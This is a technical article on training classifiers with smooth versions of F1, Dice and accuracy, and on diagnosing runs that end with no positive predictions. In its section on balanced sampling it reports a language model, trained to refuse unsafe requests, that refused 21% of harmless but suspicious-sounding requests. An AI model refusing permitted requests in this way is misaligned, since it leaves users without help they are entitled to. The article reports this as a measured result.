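Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, use a sigmoid centred on 0.5 with a steepness of 73 in their smooth formulas for accuracy, Fβ, balanced accuracy and the geometric mean of recall and specificity. The sigmoid must be steep enough to move every score further from 0.5, but not so steep that the computer rounds a result to exactly 0 or 1. If scores can come within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0 or 1, the steepness must be between 69.08 and 73.47. They chose the largest whole number in that range because training was faster with a steeper curve in a test, where a steepness of 10 did better than 5, and 5 better than 1. At 100, training stopped abruptly.

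The second requirement only rules out a slope of exactly zero, so even the slope of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the table satisfies it. With this design, most of the learning has to come from cases with scores near 0.5, and a positive case whose score drifts far below 0.5 is very hard to recover.

#### A loss that adds up case by case

Lee and colleagues wanted a loss that is a sum over cases, so that batches represent the dataset properly. They took the condition that the gradient of Fβ satisfies at its maximum and looked for a per-case loss with the same condition at its minimum. For F1, the loss is −log s for a positive case and log(π/(1 − π) + s) for a negative one. Each class is weighted in inverse proportion to its frequency.

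The match depends on approximating the average of log s over a class by the log of the average of s, which is accurate only if the scores within each class are similar. They aren't similar in the screening example, where minimising the loss separately for each group gives scores of 0.007 for group A and 1 for both B and C. The average of −log s over the positive cases is then 1.13, while −log of their average score is 0.25.

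At a threshold of 0.5, an ideal model trained on this loss flags every case with η of at least π/(1 + 2π), or 0.019, which is almost the threshold for balanced accuracy. The model therefore flags B and C, for an F1 of 0.258 instead of 0.375. The loss solves the batch problem, but minimising it doesn't maximise F1 when positive cases differ widely in how easy they are to recognise.

#### EAST

With more than two classes, the model normally predicts the class with the highest score, even if that score is well below 0.5. A step at a fixed threshold doesn't describe this rule. *Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics* (2024) presents EAST, a method that extends the three-line step to multiclass problems. EAST adjusts the threshold during training and computes the soft counts for a confusion matrix with many classes. It is partly meant to let developers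 train for a stated preference, such as F0.25 when precision matters more than recall.

#### EXACT

*EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) adds random noise to the model's outputs and maximises the probability that the correct class has the highest output. This probability changes smoothly with the outputs, even though the accuracy of a single prediction jumps between 0 and 1. For two classes, the method amounts to soft accuracy with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution as the step, which gets steeper as the noise decreases. For many classes, the probability is an integral over several dimensions, which *EXACT* computes numerically. The trained model predicts without noise.

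The motivating example for EXACT has three cases with one feature x. The two negative cases have x = −0.25 and x = 0, and the positive case has x = 0.25. The model outputs x − b and predicts positive if this is at least 0. Cross-entropy is lowest at b = 0.7, where the model predicts all three cases negative. EXACT finds b = 0.125, which separates the classes. The example is somewhat unfair to cross-entropy because the weight on x is fixed at 1. Cross-entropy would also separate the cases if the model could learn the weight, or if the threshold were chosen after training.

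Karpukhin and colleagues describe the steepness trade-off in terms of noise. With little noise, training gets stuck at a poor solution near where it started, but with a lot of noise, the loss reflects little except how common each class is. They therefore start with a lot of noise and then reduce it. They use a fixed schedule because the noise fell too quickly when the model controlled it. The gradient also grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, so they divide the gradient by a running average of its size.

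EXACT inherits the optimum of accuracy, so on the screening data the ideal result is still a model that flags nobody.

#### Smoothing the costs

*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* (2025) derives training losses by assuming a probability distribution for the uncertain costs of errors. Beta distributions give a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, squared error and the plain error count.

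Smoothing the costs has a different effect from smoothing the predictions. Suppose a false positive costs c, a missed positive costs 1 − c, and the classifier flags a case if its score is at least c. A positive case with score s is missed when c is above s. Averaging the cost over c from 0 to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2, which is squared error. Weighting values of c near 0 and 1 more heavily, in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), gives −log s, which is cross-entropy. Both losses are lowest at s = η, whereas soft accuracy reaches its lowest and highest values only at s = 0 and s = 1.

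### Whether soft F1 leads to the best F1

A good soft F1 is useful only if it leads to a good F1. Tsoi and colleagues argue that the two converge as the dataset grows. In their argument, a share r of the cases is positive, and the classifier flags each positive case with probability u and each negative case with probability v. They assume that the soft predictions also average u over the positive cases and v over the negative ones. Both scores then approach 2ru/(r + ru + (1 − r)v).

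The conclusion depends entirely on the averages being equal. If they are, the soft and ordinary counts agree in a large dataset, and so does every metric computed from them. But nothing in the training makes them equal. The calibrated screening model, with scores of 0.005, 0.10 and 0.375, flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5, so u and v are both 0, but its average score is 0.18 for positive cases and 0.017 for negative ones. Its F1 is 0, while its soft F1 is 0.182, or 0.115 with a sigmoid step of steepness 10. Adding more patients with the same mix of groups wouldn't change any of these numbers.

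A better argument for soft F1 is that it is a weighted average of the ordinary F1 scores at all thresholds. A case with soft prediction ŷ counts as flagged at every threshold up to ŷ, which is a share ŷ of all thresholds between 0 and 1. T is therefore the average number of true positives over all thresholds, and S is the average denominator of F1. In the batch of four, the ordinary F1 scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 0, depending on the threshold, and their weighted average is 0.545.

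An average can't be higher than its highest member, so a developer who trains on soft F1 and then searches for a threshold can find one with an F1 at least as high as the soft F1 on the same data. For example, the calibrated screening model has a soft F1 of 0.182 and an F1 of 0.375 at the best threshold. The default threshold may give an F1 lower than the soft F1.

Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for the optimum in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*. The soft predictions that maximise soft Dice are 1 where η is above half the best Dice score and 0 where it is below, and they can take other values only where η is exactly half that score. If a sequence of soft predictions approaches the best soft Dice, thresholding them at any fixed value between 0 and 1 gives yes-or-no predictions that approach the best ordinary Dice.

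The theorems allow any value of ŷ for each pixel. The experiments that confirm them also used gradient descent to adjust each pixel's value directly, starting from random numbers, on nine organ segmentation problems and nine artificial ones. The experiments test the formula, but not whether a neural network that has to predict the values from an image would reach the same optimum.

For many restricted models, the best soft F1 and the best F1 still agree. Multiplying all the weights in a model's last layer by a large number drives every score towards 0 or 1 without changing its yes-or-no predictions, so soft F1 approaches the ordinary F1. The highest soft F1 that such a model can approach is therefore at least its highest F1, and it can't be higher because soft F1 is an average of F1 over thresholds. In the earlier example with two tests, soft F1 can reach only 0.333 with test 1 but 0.429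 with test 2, so maximising it selects the right test, unlike minimising cross-entropy with or without weights.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to use soft F1, but it concerns only where the best score lies, not whether training reaches it. As the model approaches that score, its weights grow without limit and the slopes shrink toward zero. Training may also stop on the way at a worse solution, such as one that flags nobody.

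### A small change in the formula

The agreement also depends on the exact formula. Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi (2016), in *V-Net*, introduced a Dice loss for three-dimensional scans because networks often missed small organs when trained on ordinary losses. Their denominator adds the squares of the soft predictions instead of the predictions themselves:

D = 2Σyŷ / (Σŷ² + Σy²).

The squares make no difference for yes-or-no predictions, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but they change the optimum for soft predictions. The slope is zero when ηS = 2ŷT, where S is now the denominator with squares, so ŷ = η/D. Predictions can't exceed 1, so the best soft prediction is the smaller of η/D and 1.

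On the screening data, the best value of D is 0.426, and the optimal soft predictions for groups A, B and C are 0.012, 0.23 and 0.88. Each is 2.3 times its group's η, so the predictions preserve the differences in risk that the unsquared formula erases. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to η = D/2 = 0.213, slightly above the correct F1 threshold of 0.1875. Both thresholds flag only group C here, but the default of 0.5 would wrongly leave out a group with η = 0.20.

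### Bao and Sugiyama's conditions

In *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, Bao and Sugiyama (2020) build a surrogate that never exceeds the true metric. They use a loss φ(z) that is at least 1 when the output z is zero or negative and at least 0 otherwise. For F1, the surrogate subtracts φ from the count of true positives in the numerator and adds it to the counts in the denominator. Increasing the surrogate therefore raises a lower bound on F1.

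They call a surrogate calibrated if approaching its maximum always means approaching the maximum of the metric. This is a different property from calibrated scores. For F1, they prove it under three conditions:

- φ is convex, never increases with z, and has a slope almost everywhere.
- Just above z = 0, φ is at most τ times as steep as just below it, for some τ between 0 and 1.
- The highest possible surrogate F1 is at least 2τ/(1 − τ).

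Since the surrogate can't exceed 1, the third condition requires τ to be at most 1/3. For the Jaccard index, the highest surrogate value must be at least τ. Soft F1 with a sigmoid step doesn't meet these conditions because a sigmoid isn't convex.

The third condition is hard to meet. In their experiments, Bao and Sugiyama set τ to 0.33 for F1, which requires a surrogate F1 of at least 0.985. The highest true F1 in their main comparison of four datasets was 0.963. A smaller τ lowers the requirement, but it also reduces the surrogate's reward for positive predictions.

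On the screening data, no value of τ meets the guarantee's conditions with their loss, for which φ(0) = 1. Let U be the highest surrogate F1. Raising z above zero for a group increases the surrogate only if (2 + U)ητ is greater than U(1 − η). If U is at least 2τ/(1 − τ), this requires η to be above 1/2. No group has such an η, so z would be zero or negative for every case and the numerator would be at most zero, which contradicts U being positive. The same argument applies to any dataset in which η never exceeds 1/2, and on such data the all-negative classifier maximises accuracy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the datasets where developers have most reason to replace accuracy with F1. The surrogate may still work there, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bao and Sugiyama leave the necessary conditions as an open problem.

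Bao and Sugiyama's method also removes much of the bias from small samples. The direction of the gradient depends on products of averages, such as the average numerator times the average slope of the denominator. Estimating both averages from the same cases biases the result, so the method splits the sample in half and takes one average from each half. This makes the estimated direction correct on average. Training first raises the numerator until it is positive, then maximises the whole ratio. Both stages lead to a global optimum for linear models, but not necessarily for neural networks.

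For problems where each case can have several labels, *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for the Multi-Label F-Measure* (2020) constructs a convex surrogate with the same kind of guarantee. The surrogate splits a problem with s labels into s² + 1 yes-or-no problems (401 for 20 labels, 6,401 for 80), which standard methods such as logistic regression can solve. As the solutions to these problems approach the optimum, the Fβ of the combined predictions also approaches its optimum.

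### Soft Dice and predicted volume

Even when soft F1 leads to the best F1, the scores stop being probabilities. This matters in medical imaging, where doctors often want the volume of a tumour or of damaged tissue. If every score equals η, the sum of the scores is the expected volume. If the scores are 0 or 1, the sum is the volume of the region that maximises Dice, which may be quite different from the expected volume.

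Suppose 1 ml of a scan certainly belongs to a tumour, and each small part of another 4 ml independently has probability η = 0.4 of belonging to it. The expected volume is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 ml. Including the uncertain region gives a Dice score of 5.2/7.6 = 0.68, and leaving it out gives 2/3.6 = 0.56. The best prediction for Dice is therefore 5 ml, almost twice the expected volume.

Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019) show in *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias* that the direction of the error depends on how the uncertainty is divided. If the 4 ml are either all tumour or all healthy, the best choice switches from leaving the region out to including it at η = 0.5. At η = 0.4, leaving it out gives an expected Dice of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for including it, so the predicted volume is 1 ml, which is too low. With 4 or 16 independent regions, the threshold is lower, and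 it falls further as the uncertain volume grows. Real images usually contain many partly independent regions, so overestimates are more likely.

The 2023 paper by Nordström and colleagues proves that the limits given earlier for F1 also apply to soft Dice, so the predicted share of the image lies between π² and 1. Their 2022 paper proves that accuracy and Dice have the same best predictions if the predicted volume is fixed, so the best predictions for the two metrics differ only in how much of the image they include.

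Bertels and colleagues tested the effect on four tasks with networks trained on either cross-entropy or soft Dice. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) added a larger network in *Theoretical Analysis and Experimental Validation of Volume Bias of Soft Dice*. The table shows the mean predicted volume minus the true volume, in millilitres, for three of the tasks. U-Net is a common type of network for segmentation.

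| Task and training loss | Logistic regression | Medium U-Net | Large U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, cross-entropy | −2.8 | −6.8 | −3.2 |
| Brain tumours, soft Dice | +276.4 | −1.9 | −4.0 |
| Stroke damage after treatment, cross-entropy | +15.7 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Stroke damage after treatment, soft Dice | +82.4 | +13.4 | +2.5 |
| Acute stroke damage, cross-entropy | +0.8 | −0.9 | +3.6 |
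| Acute stroke damage, soft Dice | +34.0 | +5.4 | +6.5 |

Logistic regression leaves a lot of uncertainty because it can't use the surroundings of a pixel, and soft Dice then leads to huge overestimates. On the fourth task, outlining molars in dental X-rays, the overestimate was about 30,000 pixels in images of 50,176. (The 2021 paper prints this result as 302.29 thousand pixels, which is more than the whole image, so the 2019 unit of hundreds must be the right one.)

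The better networks largely remove the bias for molars and brain tumours, which are visible in the scans. In the stroke tasks, experts marked the damage on different scans from those given to the network, so uncertainty remains even for a good model. With the large U-Net, the overestimate under soft Dice is statistically significant only for acute stroke damage, where the cross-entropy model's volumes are also too high. The stroke datasets have only 43 and 94 patients, and there was no separate test set.

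With the medium U-Net, for example, soft Dice did raise the Dice score for damage after treatment from 0.177 to 0.343. Part of this gain may come from the threshold, because the cross-entropy model used 0.5. If the best achievable Dice is near 0.34, the threshold that maximizes it is about half that, or 0.17. At 0.5, the cross-entropy model's outlines were 23.0 ml too small on average, although the volume obtained by summing its scores was only 2.9 ml too low. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much soft Dice would improve on cross-entropy with a tuned threshold.

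Individual volume errors also varied less under soft Dice, so an unbiased average doesn't make cross-entropy more accurate for every patient. Bertels and colleagues recommend considering cross-entropy when volume matters and the uncertainty is high or unknown, and soft Dice when the aim is a high Dice score and the uncertainty is low. In the 2021 paper, they also suggest correcting the volumes after training on soft Dice. The common practice of training on cross-entropy first and then on soft Dice didn't generally remove the bias.

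## How training ends with no positive predictions

A classifier that predicts no positives may only need a threshold below 0.5, and on some data predicting no positives is the most accurate choice. In other cases a better classifier exists, but training still ends with one that predicts no positives. The scores can fall to zero before the model has learned to use the features, or training can stall where the gradient is close to zero. The loss on small batches can also favor predicting no positives, even though the metric on the whole dataset doesn't.

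### Scores that sink before the model uses the features

Early in training, a network barely distinguishes one case from another. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks first learn the best constant output and ignore the input. The paper proves this for simple linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants inside the network). A linear network learns the strongest patterns in its data fastest, and a bias term strengthens the pattern that all cases share. The researchers also observed this early stage in image networks, and in people who learned a similar task over three days.

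The best constant score depends on the loss. If every case has the same score p, soft accuracy is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the model's unbounded output z is (2π − 1)p(1 − p). When fewer than half of all cases are positive, this slope is negative at every p, so training drives p towards 0. Under cross-entropy, p settles at the prevalence π instead.

At a score of 0.02 in the screening example, each positive case pushes its own logit up with a slope of 0.98 under cross-entropy but only 0.0196 under soft accuracy. Soft F1 over the whole dataset, by contrast, pushes the same model towards flagging everyone. If every case gets the same score p, soft F1 equals 2πp/(π + p), where π is the share of positive cases, and this rises from 0.02 at p = 0.02 to 0.039 at p = 1.

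Training on soft accuracy can do lasting damage even when a single feature identifies every positive patient. Suppose a blood test gives x = 1 for the 200 positive patients and x = 0 for everyone else. The model computes z = b + wx, and b and w start at 0, so every score starts at 0.5. At that point, the slope of soft accuracy is −0.24 for the bias b and +0.005 for w. The bias therefore falls 48 times as fast as w rises, and the positive patients' scores fall along with everyone else's.

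As the scores fall, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks both slopes. The positive patients' scores would start to recover once w reached about 3.2, but by then they would be around 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. With a step size of 1, reaching that value of w would take more than 10¹⁹ steps. A perfect classifier exists, but in practice training ends at 98% accuracy with no patients flagged. Under cross-entropy, the same model scores the positive patients above 0.5 within about 300 steps.

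Rescaling the feature prevents this. Developers commonly give x a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes x 7 for the positive patients and −0.14 for the others. The slope for w is then much larger, and the positive patients' scores rise from the first step. Whether soft accuracy collapses therefore depends on how quickly the model separates the classes compared with how quickly the bias falls.

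Tsoi and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind on a mammography dataset in which 2.3% of cases are positive. Networks trained on soft accuracy had an F1 of 0.00, averaged over ten runs and over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would not have helped. Networks trained on soft F1 reached an F1 of 0.63. They were also slightly more accurate, at 0.98 compared with 0.97, so training on soft accuracy had missed a classifier that was more accurate than one that flags nobody.

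On credit-card fraud data with only 0.17% positives, soft accuracy did better, with a mean F1 of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.33, as would happen if two of the ten runs had collapsed and the other eight had scored about 0.78. The rarity of positives therefore doesn't determine the outcome on its own. Fraud may have been easier to separate early in training.

To test for this cause, a developer can train the same network on cross-entropy and look at its scores. If some groups of cases turn out to be mostly positive, a better classifier than all-negative exists and the soft-accuracy run failed to find it. The developer can then continue training on soft accuracy from the cross-entropy model (a warm start). The groups now have different scores, and the average slope for a group with score s and fraction of positives η is (2η − 1)s(1 − s), so training raises the score wherever η is above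 1/2.

A warm start can't help in the original screening example, because flagging nobody is the most accurate rule there, so the developer has to change the metric.

### Rare classes that cross-entropy learns late

Cross-entropy has a milder version of the same problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes how recall for the rare class drops at first because the common class dominates the gradient. The network learns the rare class later, so if the developer stops training too early, the result looks like a collapse.

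Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how long this phase can last in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They first trained an image network only on the majority group, then continued on all the data, about 3% of which belonged to the minority. The network took 469 epochs (passes through the data) on average to settle at a solution that fitted both groups. The weights of this solution differed from those of the majority-only solution by only about 0.6% of their overall size, and the gradients between the two solutions were tiny.

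If the minority is the positive class, a network that fits only the majority predicts all negatives. Bachoc and colleagues note that common training budgets are a few hundred epochs, so a run could easily end before the network learns the positives. Positives contribute little to the average loss, so a developer should plot their loss separately and keep training while it is falling. Switching optimisers may not be enough, because the same delay appeared with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent.

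Milletari and colleagues introduced their Dice loss to prevent this kind of failure. On 30 prostate test scans, their network reached a mean Dice score of 0.869 when trained on the Dice loss and 0.739 when trained on weighted cross-entropy. But training on a Dice or soft F1 loss can also end with no positive predictions.

### Flat gradients near zero

The all-negative classifier is never optimal for soft F1 if the data contain a positive case, and the slopes with respect to the scores point away from it. Kervadec and de Bruijne (2023), in *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it*, show that no slope can exceed 2/S in size, where S is the denominator of soft F1. When all scores are near 0, the slope is almost exactly at this limit for positives and almost 0 for negatives.

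But the factor s(1 − s) in the slope with respect to z almost cancels this push. The table shows this slope for one positive case when all 10,000 screening cases have the same score. The slopes are multiplied by 10,000 for readability, and they all push the score up.

| Score of every case | Cross-entropy | Soft accuracy | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.97 |
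| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

At a score of 0.02, the gradient of soft F1 is about as large as that of cross-entropy, so a model that has learned only the prevalence can still improve. At 0.0001, the gradient is only about a hundredth as large. A model's scores can fall that low because of its starting weights, one oversized update or an earlier phase of training on another loss. A steep, smooth approximation of the threshold, such as the one in AnyLoss, greatly widens the range of scores where the gradient is close to zero.

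*Beyond scalar losses* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, points out that the flatness affects confident predictions whether they are right or wrong. Under the Dice loss, pixels with scores near 0.5 have the most influence on training, and confident predictions have almost none.

A developer can detect this cause by adding up the slopes of the loss with respect to z separately for positive and negative cases. In a plateau, both totals are tiny and the loss hardly changes. If the total for positives is much larger under cross-entropy at the same scores, the smooth metric is causing the stall. *Dynamic Resolution Routing for Efficient Egocentric Grounding* (2026), a paper on first-person vision, compares several losses using these totals and warns that a fixed class weight can balance them on average but not in every image or at every stage of training.

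The optimiser also matters. Kervadec and de Bruijne trained networks to outline hearts and prostates. With plain gradient descent, some losses stalled for a while, but with Adam all of them converged at a similar speed. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient still moves. In the blood-test example, Adam would raise w about as fast as it lowered b, keeping the positive patients' scores near 0.5 while the other patients' scores fell.

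They also replaced the Dice gradient with two constants, −1.9 for pixels inside an organ and 0.1 for those outside. With Adam, these constants gave a mean Dice score of 83.0% on the hearts, compared with 82.2% for the real Dice loss. The sign of the gradient therefore seems to matter more than its size, as long as the optimiser corrects for size. But Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸, so it can't correct for gradients far smaller than that.

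### Warm starts and mixed losses

A warm start also helps with soft F1. In the calibrated screening model, group C has a score of 0.375, where the factor s(1 − s) is 0.23, so the gradient is far from zero and training raises the score further.

Starting soft F1 training from a good model also helps show why an earlier run ended with no positive predictions. If the model keeps its positive predictions, the earlier run had stalled. If they disappear while the loss improves, the all-negative classifier has a lower loss than the starting model, and better optimisation will only produce it sooner.

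Another common fix is to add cross-entropy to the smooth metric. When all scores are near 0, cross-entropy provides the gradient that soft F1 lacks for raising the scores of positive examples. According to Kervadec and de Bruijne, nnU-Net, a widely used system for medical image segmentation, trains on cross-entropy plus Dice by default. *DA-SegFormer* (2026), a model for assessing disaster damage from images, combines Dice with a version of cross-entropy that concentrates on the hardest pixels.

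When the training loss gives equal weight to mean cross-entropy and one minus soft F1, the scores in the screening example settle at about 0.0005 for group A, 0.02 for B and 0.94 for C. At the default threshold, the model flags only group C, which is the best rule for F1. The true probabilities are 0.005, 0.10 and 0.375. The scores are much closer to the optimum of soft F1 than to these values, so a developer who needs probabilities still has to recalibrate the scores.

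### Batches without positive cases

Training on F1 usually means computing it on each batch and averaging the results. If a batch contains no positive cases and the model flags none, F1 is 0/0. Many implementations set this to 1, because the model has made no mistakes. A single false positive in such a batch lowers the batch's F1 from 1 to 0.

In the screening example, a random batch of 32 has no positives with probability 0.98³², or 0.524. The all-negative classifier scores 1 on these batches and 0 on all others, so its average score is also 0.524.

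For a rule that flags group C, a random case is a true positive with probability 0.0075, a false positive with probability 0.0125 and a false negative with probability 0.0125. The probability that a batch of 32 contains none of these is 0.9675³², or 0.347, and such a batch scores 1. The other batches add 0.170, so the rule's average score is 0.517. This is lower than the all-negative classifier's average, even though flagging group C is the best rule for the whole dataset.

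| Flagged groups | F1 on all 10,000 cases | Batches of 32, 0/0 = 1 | Batches of 32, 0/0 = 0 | Batches of 256, 0/0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.524 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.517 | 0.170 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0.258 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.04 |

The all-negative classifier scores highest for batches of up to 34 cases. With batches of 256, almost every batch contains a positive case, and flagging group C is clearly best.

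Setting 0/0 to 0 makes predicting all negatives the worst rule at every batch size. A batch without positives then scores 0 whatever the model predicts, so it doesn't affect training. But in batches of 32, flagging both B and C gets the highest average, even though it flags too many examples. This happens because the ignored batches contain many of the false positives, and the remaining batches have a higher share of positives than the whole dataset. Only larger batches bring the average close to the real F1.

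#### Boin and colleagues' roof-damage experiment

Boin, Roth and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for the Dice loss (one minus soft Dice) in *Multi-class segmentation under severe class imbalance*. Suppose only one batch in every k contains positive pixels. A model that predicts no positives has a loss of 0 on the other k − 1 batches and at most 1 on the batch with positives, so its average loss is at most 1/k. A model with imperfect precision will probably have false positives in more than one of the batches without positives. Its loss is close to 1 on each of those, so its average loss is above 1/k.

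This problem occurred with a network trained on satellite images taken after 19 natural disasters. The network had to label each pixel as background or as a roof with one of four levels of damage. Background made up 96.4% of the pixels, and each of the three rarer classes (minor damage, major damage and destroyed) appeared in only 11% to 12% of the image patches. The network was trained with a separate Dice loss for each damage class, using eight patches per batch.

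If the patches are shuffled independently, about 39% of batches contain no destroyed roofs. A model that never predicts this class then has an average Dice score of 0.39. A model with a few false positives in every batch without destroyed roofs would need to average 0.63 on the other batches to match it. In a related experiment, networks that detected only destroyed roofs reached an F1 of 0.47 to 0.55. A useful model could therefore easily have a lower average Dice score than one that ignores destroyed roofs.

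The baseline network had an F1 of zero on all three rarer classes. Its macro-F1 of 17.4% came entirely from an F1 of about 70% on undamaged roofs. The failure was hard to see from micro-F1 alone, which was 60.2%. Boin and colleagues then made sure every batch contained at least one patch with each damage class. This change alone raised macro-F1 to 53.3% and micro-F1 to 65.2%. Three further changes to the network raised macro-F1 to 57.3%.

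The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the new batches also included the rarer classes more often, which could have helped by itself. Another run kept the old batches but scored each class separately, instead of making the scores add up to 1. This raised macro-F1 to 32.4%, so batches without positives can't have been the whole cause. Each setup was also trained only once.

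#### The smoothing constant

Gradient descent may not move towards the classifier with the best average score in small batches. Whether it does depends on how the program avoids dividing by zero. Most implementations add a small constant ε to both the numerator and the denominator, so soft F1 becomes (2T + ε)/(S + ε), where T is the soft number of true positives and S is the number of actual positives plus the sum of the soft predictions.

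In a batch without positives, this equals ε/(V + ε), where V is the sum of the soft predictions. It is 1 if V = 0, and its slope with respect to each soft prediction is −ε/(V + ε)². If V = 1, the slope is −0.25 for ε = 1 but about −10⁻⁷ for ε = 10⁻⁷. When ε is tiny, these batches therefore have almost no effect on gradient descent until V is nearly 0.

A large constant also changes what happens in batches that do contain positives. Suppose every case in a batch of n has score p, and a of the cases are positive. The smoothed soft F1 is (2ap + ε)/(a + np + ε), which rises with p only if 2a(a + ε) is greater than nε. For a batch with the average share of positives, this means

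n > ε(1 − 2π)/(2π²).

At a prevalence of 2% and with ε = 1, soft F1 pushes a model that has learned only the prevalence towards all-positive predictions when the batch has more than 1,200 cases. In smaller batches, it pushes the model towards all-negative predictions, and once the scores are near 0, the flat gradient can keep them there. With ε = 10⁻⁷, any ordinary batch with at least one positive case pushes the scores up.

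Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues tested this on brain scans in *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels* (2022). They erased the tumour labels of 75 patients with low-grade tumours and kept those of 210 patients with high-grade ones. With Dice computed separately for each scan and ε = 10⁻⁷, the network learned nothing from the scans without positives, as the formula predicts, and still outlined low-grade tumours with a Dice score of 0.88.

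Adding up the counts over batches of two scans before computing Dice changed the result. A scan with erased labels could now share a batch with a labelled one, so false positives in the unlabelled scan lowered the score. The network learned to leave low-grade tumours unmarked, and its Dice score on them fell to 0.24. Setting ε to the average tumour volume in voxels had a similar effect. The network still marked high-grade tumours, and its Dice score on them fell only from 0.89 to about 0.83. Learning from scans without positives is useful when the correct output is empty.

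Training can also fail when ε is small. *Multiview and Multiclass Image Segmentation using Deep Learning in Fetal Echocardiography* (Wong, Sinkovskaya and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to outline 14 structures in ultrasound images of fetal hearts. The images showed two views of the heart, and 13 of the structures each appeared in only one view. When the network trained on both views, the Dice scores for some structures suddenly dropped to zero while the loss kept improving.

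Researchers traced one such collapse to ε, the smoothing constant in the Dice score, although it was only about 10⁻⁷. Such a small constant mattered because their loss used the logarithm of the Dice score. In an image without the structure to be segmented, the slope of that logarithm is −1/(V + ε), where V is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. The slope stays steep as V shrinks, so these images pushed the probabilities down hard. The loss also included cross-entropy, so adding cross-entropy doesn't always prevent a collapse.

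Wong and colleagues removed ε from the formula and kept the scores from falling below a tiny positive number. The Dice score for a missing structure was then always 0, whatever the network predicted, so that score had no effect on training. The new network reached an average Dice score of 79%, and its results were within one percentage point of those from networks trained on each view separately.

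If memory limits the batch size, another fix is to add up the counts from several batches before computing F1. The Dice loss in V-Net worked with only two scans per batch, but every training scan showed a prostate. Whether the loss prevents or causes missed positives can therefore depend on the dataset.

### Balanced sampling

Putting positives into every batch prevents the empty-batch problem but changes the prevalence during training. In the screening example, if half of each batch is positive, flagging only group C gives an F1 of 0.54, flagging B and C gives 0.83, and flagging everyone gives 0.67. Training on soft F1 then leads the model to flag B and C, although flagging only C is best on the real population.

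A threshold search can't correct this if soft F1 has pushed the scores of both groups to 1. With cross-entropy on the same balanced batches, the two groups keep different scores, and a threshold between those scores restores the best F1. A developer who uses balanced sampling with soft F1 should therefore add only as many positives as necessary, or weight the sampled cases to restore the original prevalence.

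The most detailed recent comparison of repairs uses cross-entropy instead of F1. Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained language models to choose between answering a request, waiting for more information, asking for clarification and refusing it as unsafe. Unsafe requests made up only about 0.25% of the training data. They tested four training methods:

- ordinary cross-entropy;
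- cross-entropy with weights of 10 for clarification and 20 for refusal;
- logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to the model's outputs during training;
- balanced sampling, which draws the four classes equally often.

They also varied the output layer used to make the choice. Two versions used the layer that predicts words, and two used a separate layer. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that BERT-base, a small model, correctly refused.

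| Output layer | Cross-entropy | Class weights | Logit adjustment | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, choice competes with all words | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Shared, only the four choices compete | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Separate, reads a reserved position | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Separate, reads a summary of the input | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Balanced sampling was the only method that worked with all four output layers. Class weights worked perfectly with a separate layer but produced no correct refusals with a shared one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, both shared layers had an F1 of zero for clarification, so cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee that a model will predict a rare class.

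Preeti and colleagues suggest that shared layers are fragile because the labels for the four choices never appear in ordinary text. Learning to predict words therefore lowers these labels' scores, and a rare class provides few examples to raise them again. This explains why a separate layer helps, but not why class weights did worse than no weights in a shared layer.

The table is based on one run per combination, and all the results are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 unsafe requests. Three further runs confirmed the result for balanced sampling with the second shared layer. But that model was also too cautious, refusing 21% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in another test, compared with 4.5% for a model with a separate layer and class weights.

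Balanced sampling also failed with a much larger model, LLaDA-8B, when the labels used a shared output layer. The F1 for clarification was still zero, while a separate layer brought it to 1.00. The labels were new to this model and started with extremely low scores, and balanced sampling didn't raise them enough because the shared layer kept them low.

### Finding the cause

The cheapest checks need no retraining, so a developer should start with those.

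1. Compute the metric for both constant classifiers. If the trained model has exactly the accuracy of all-negative, use a calibrated cross-entropy model to check whether any group has η above 1/2. If none does, the metric is the cause, and changes to the training won't help.

2. Count the positive predictions for each class, on both the training data and the held-out data. An F1 of 0 can also mean that the model flags some cases but gets them all wrong. If it finds positives in the training data but none in the held-out data, it has overfitted or the data differ, and the training loss is probably not to blame. Averages over classes can hide a class with no positive predictions, as micro-F1 did for the damaged roofs.

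3. Search for a better threshold, as described earlier, before changing the training. Use the unbounded outputs z, because rounding can make very small scores look identical.

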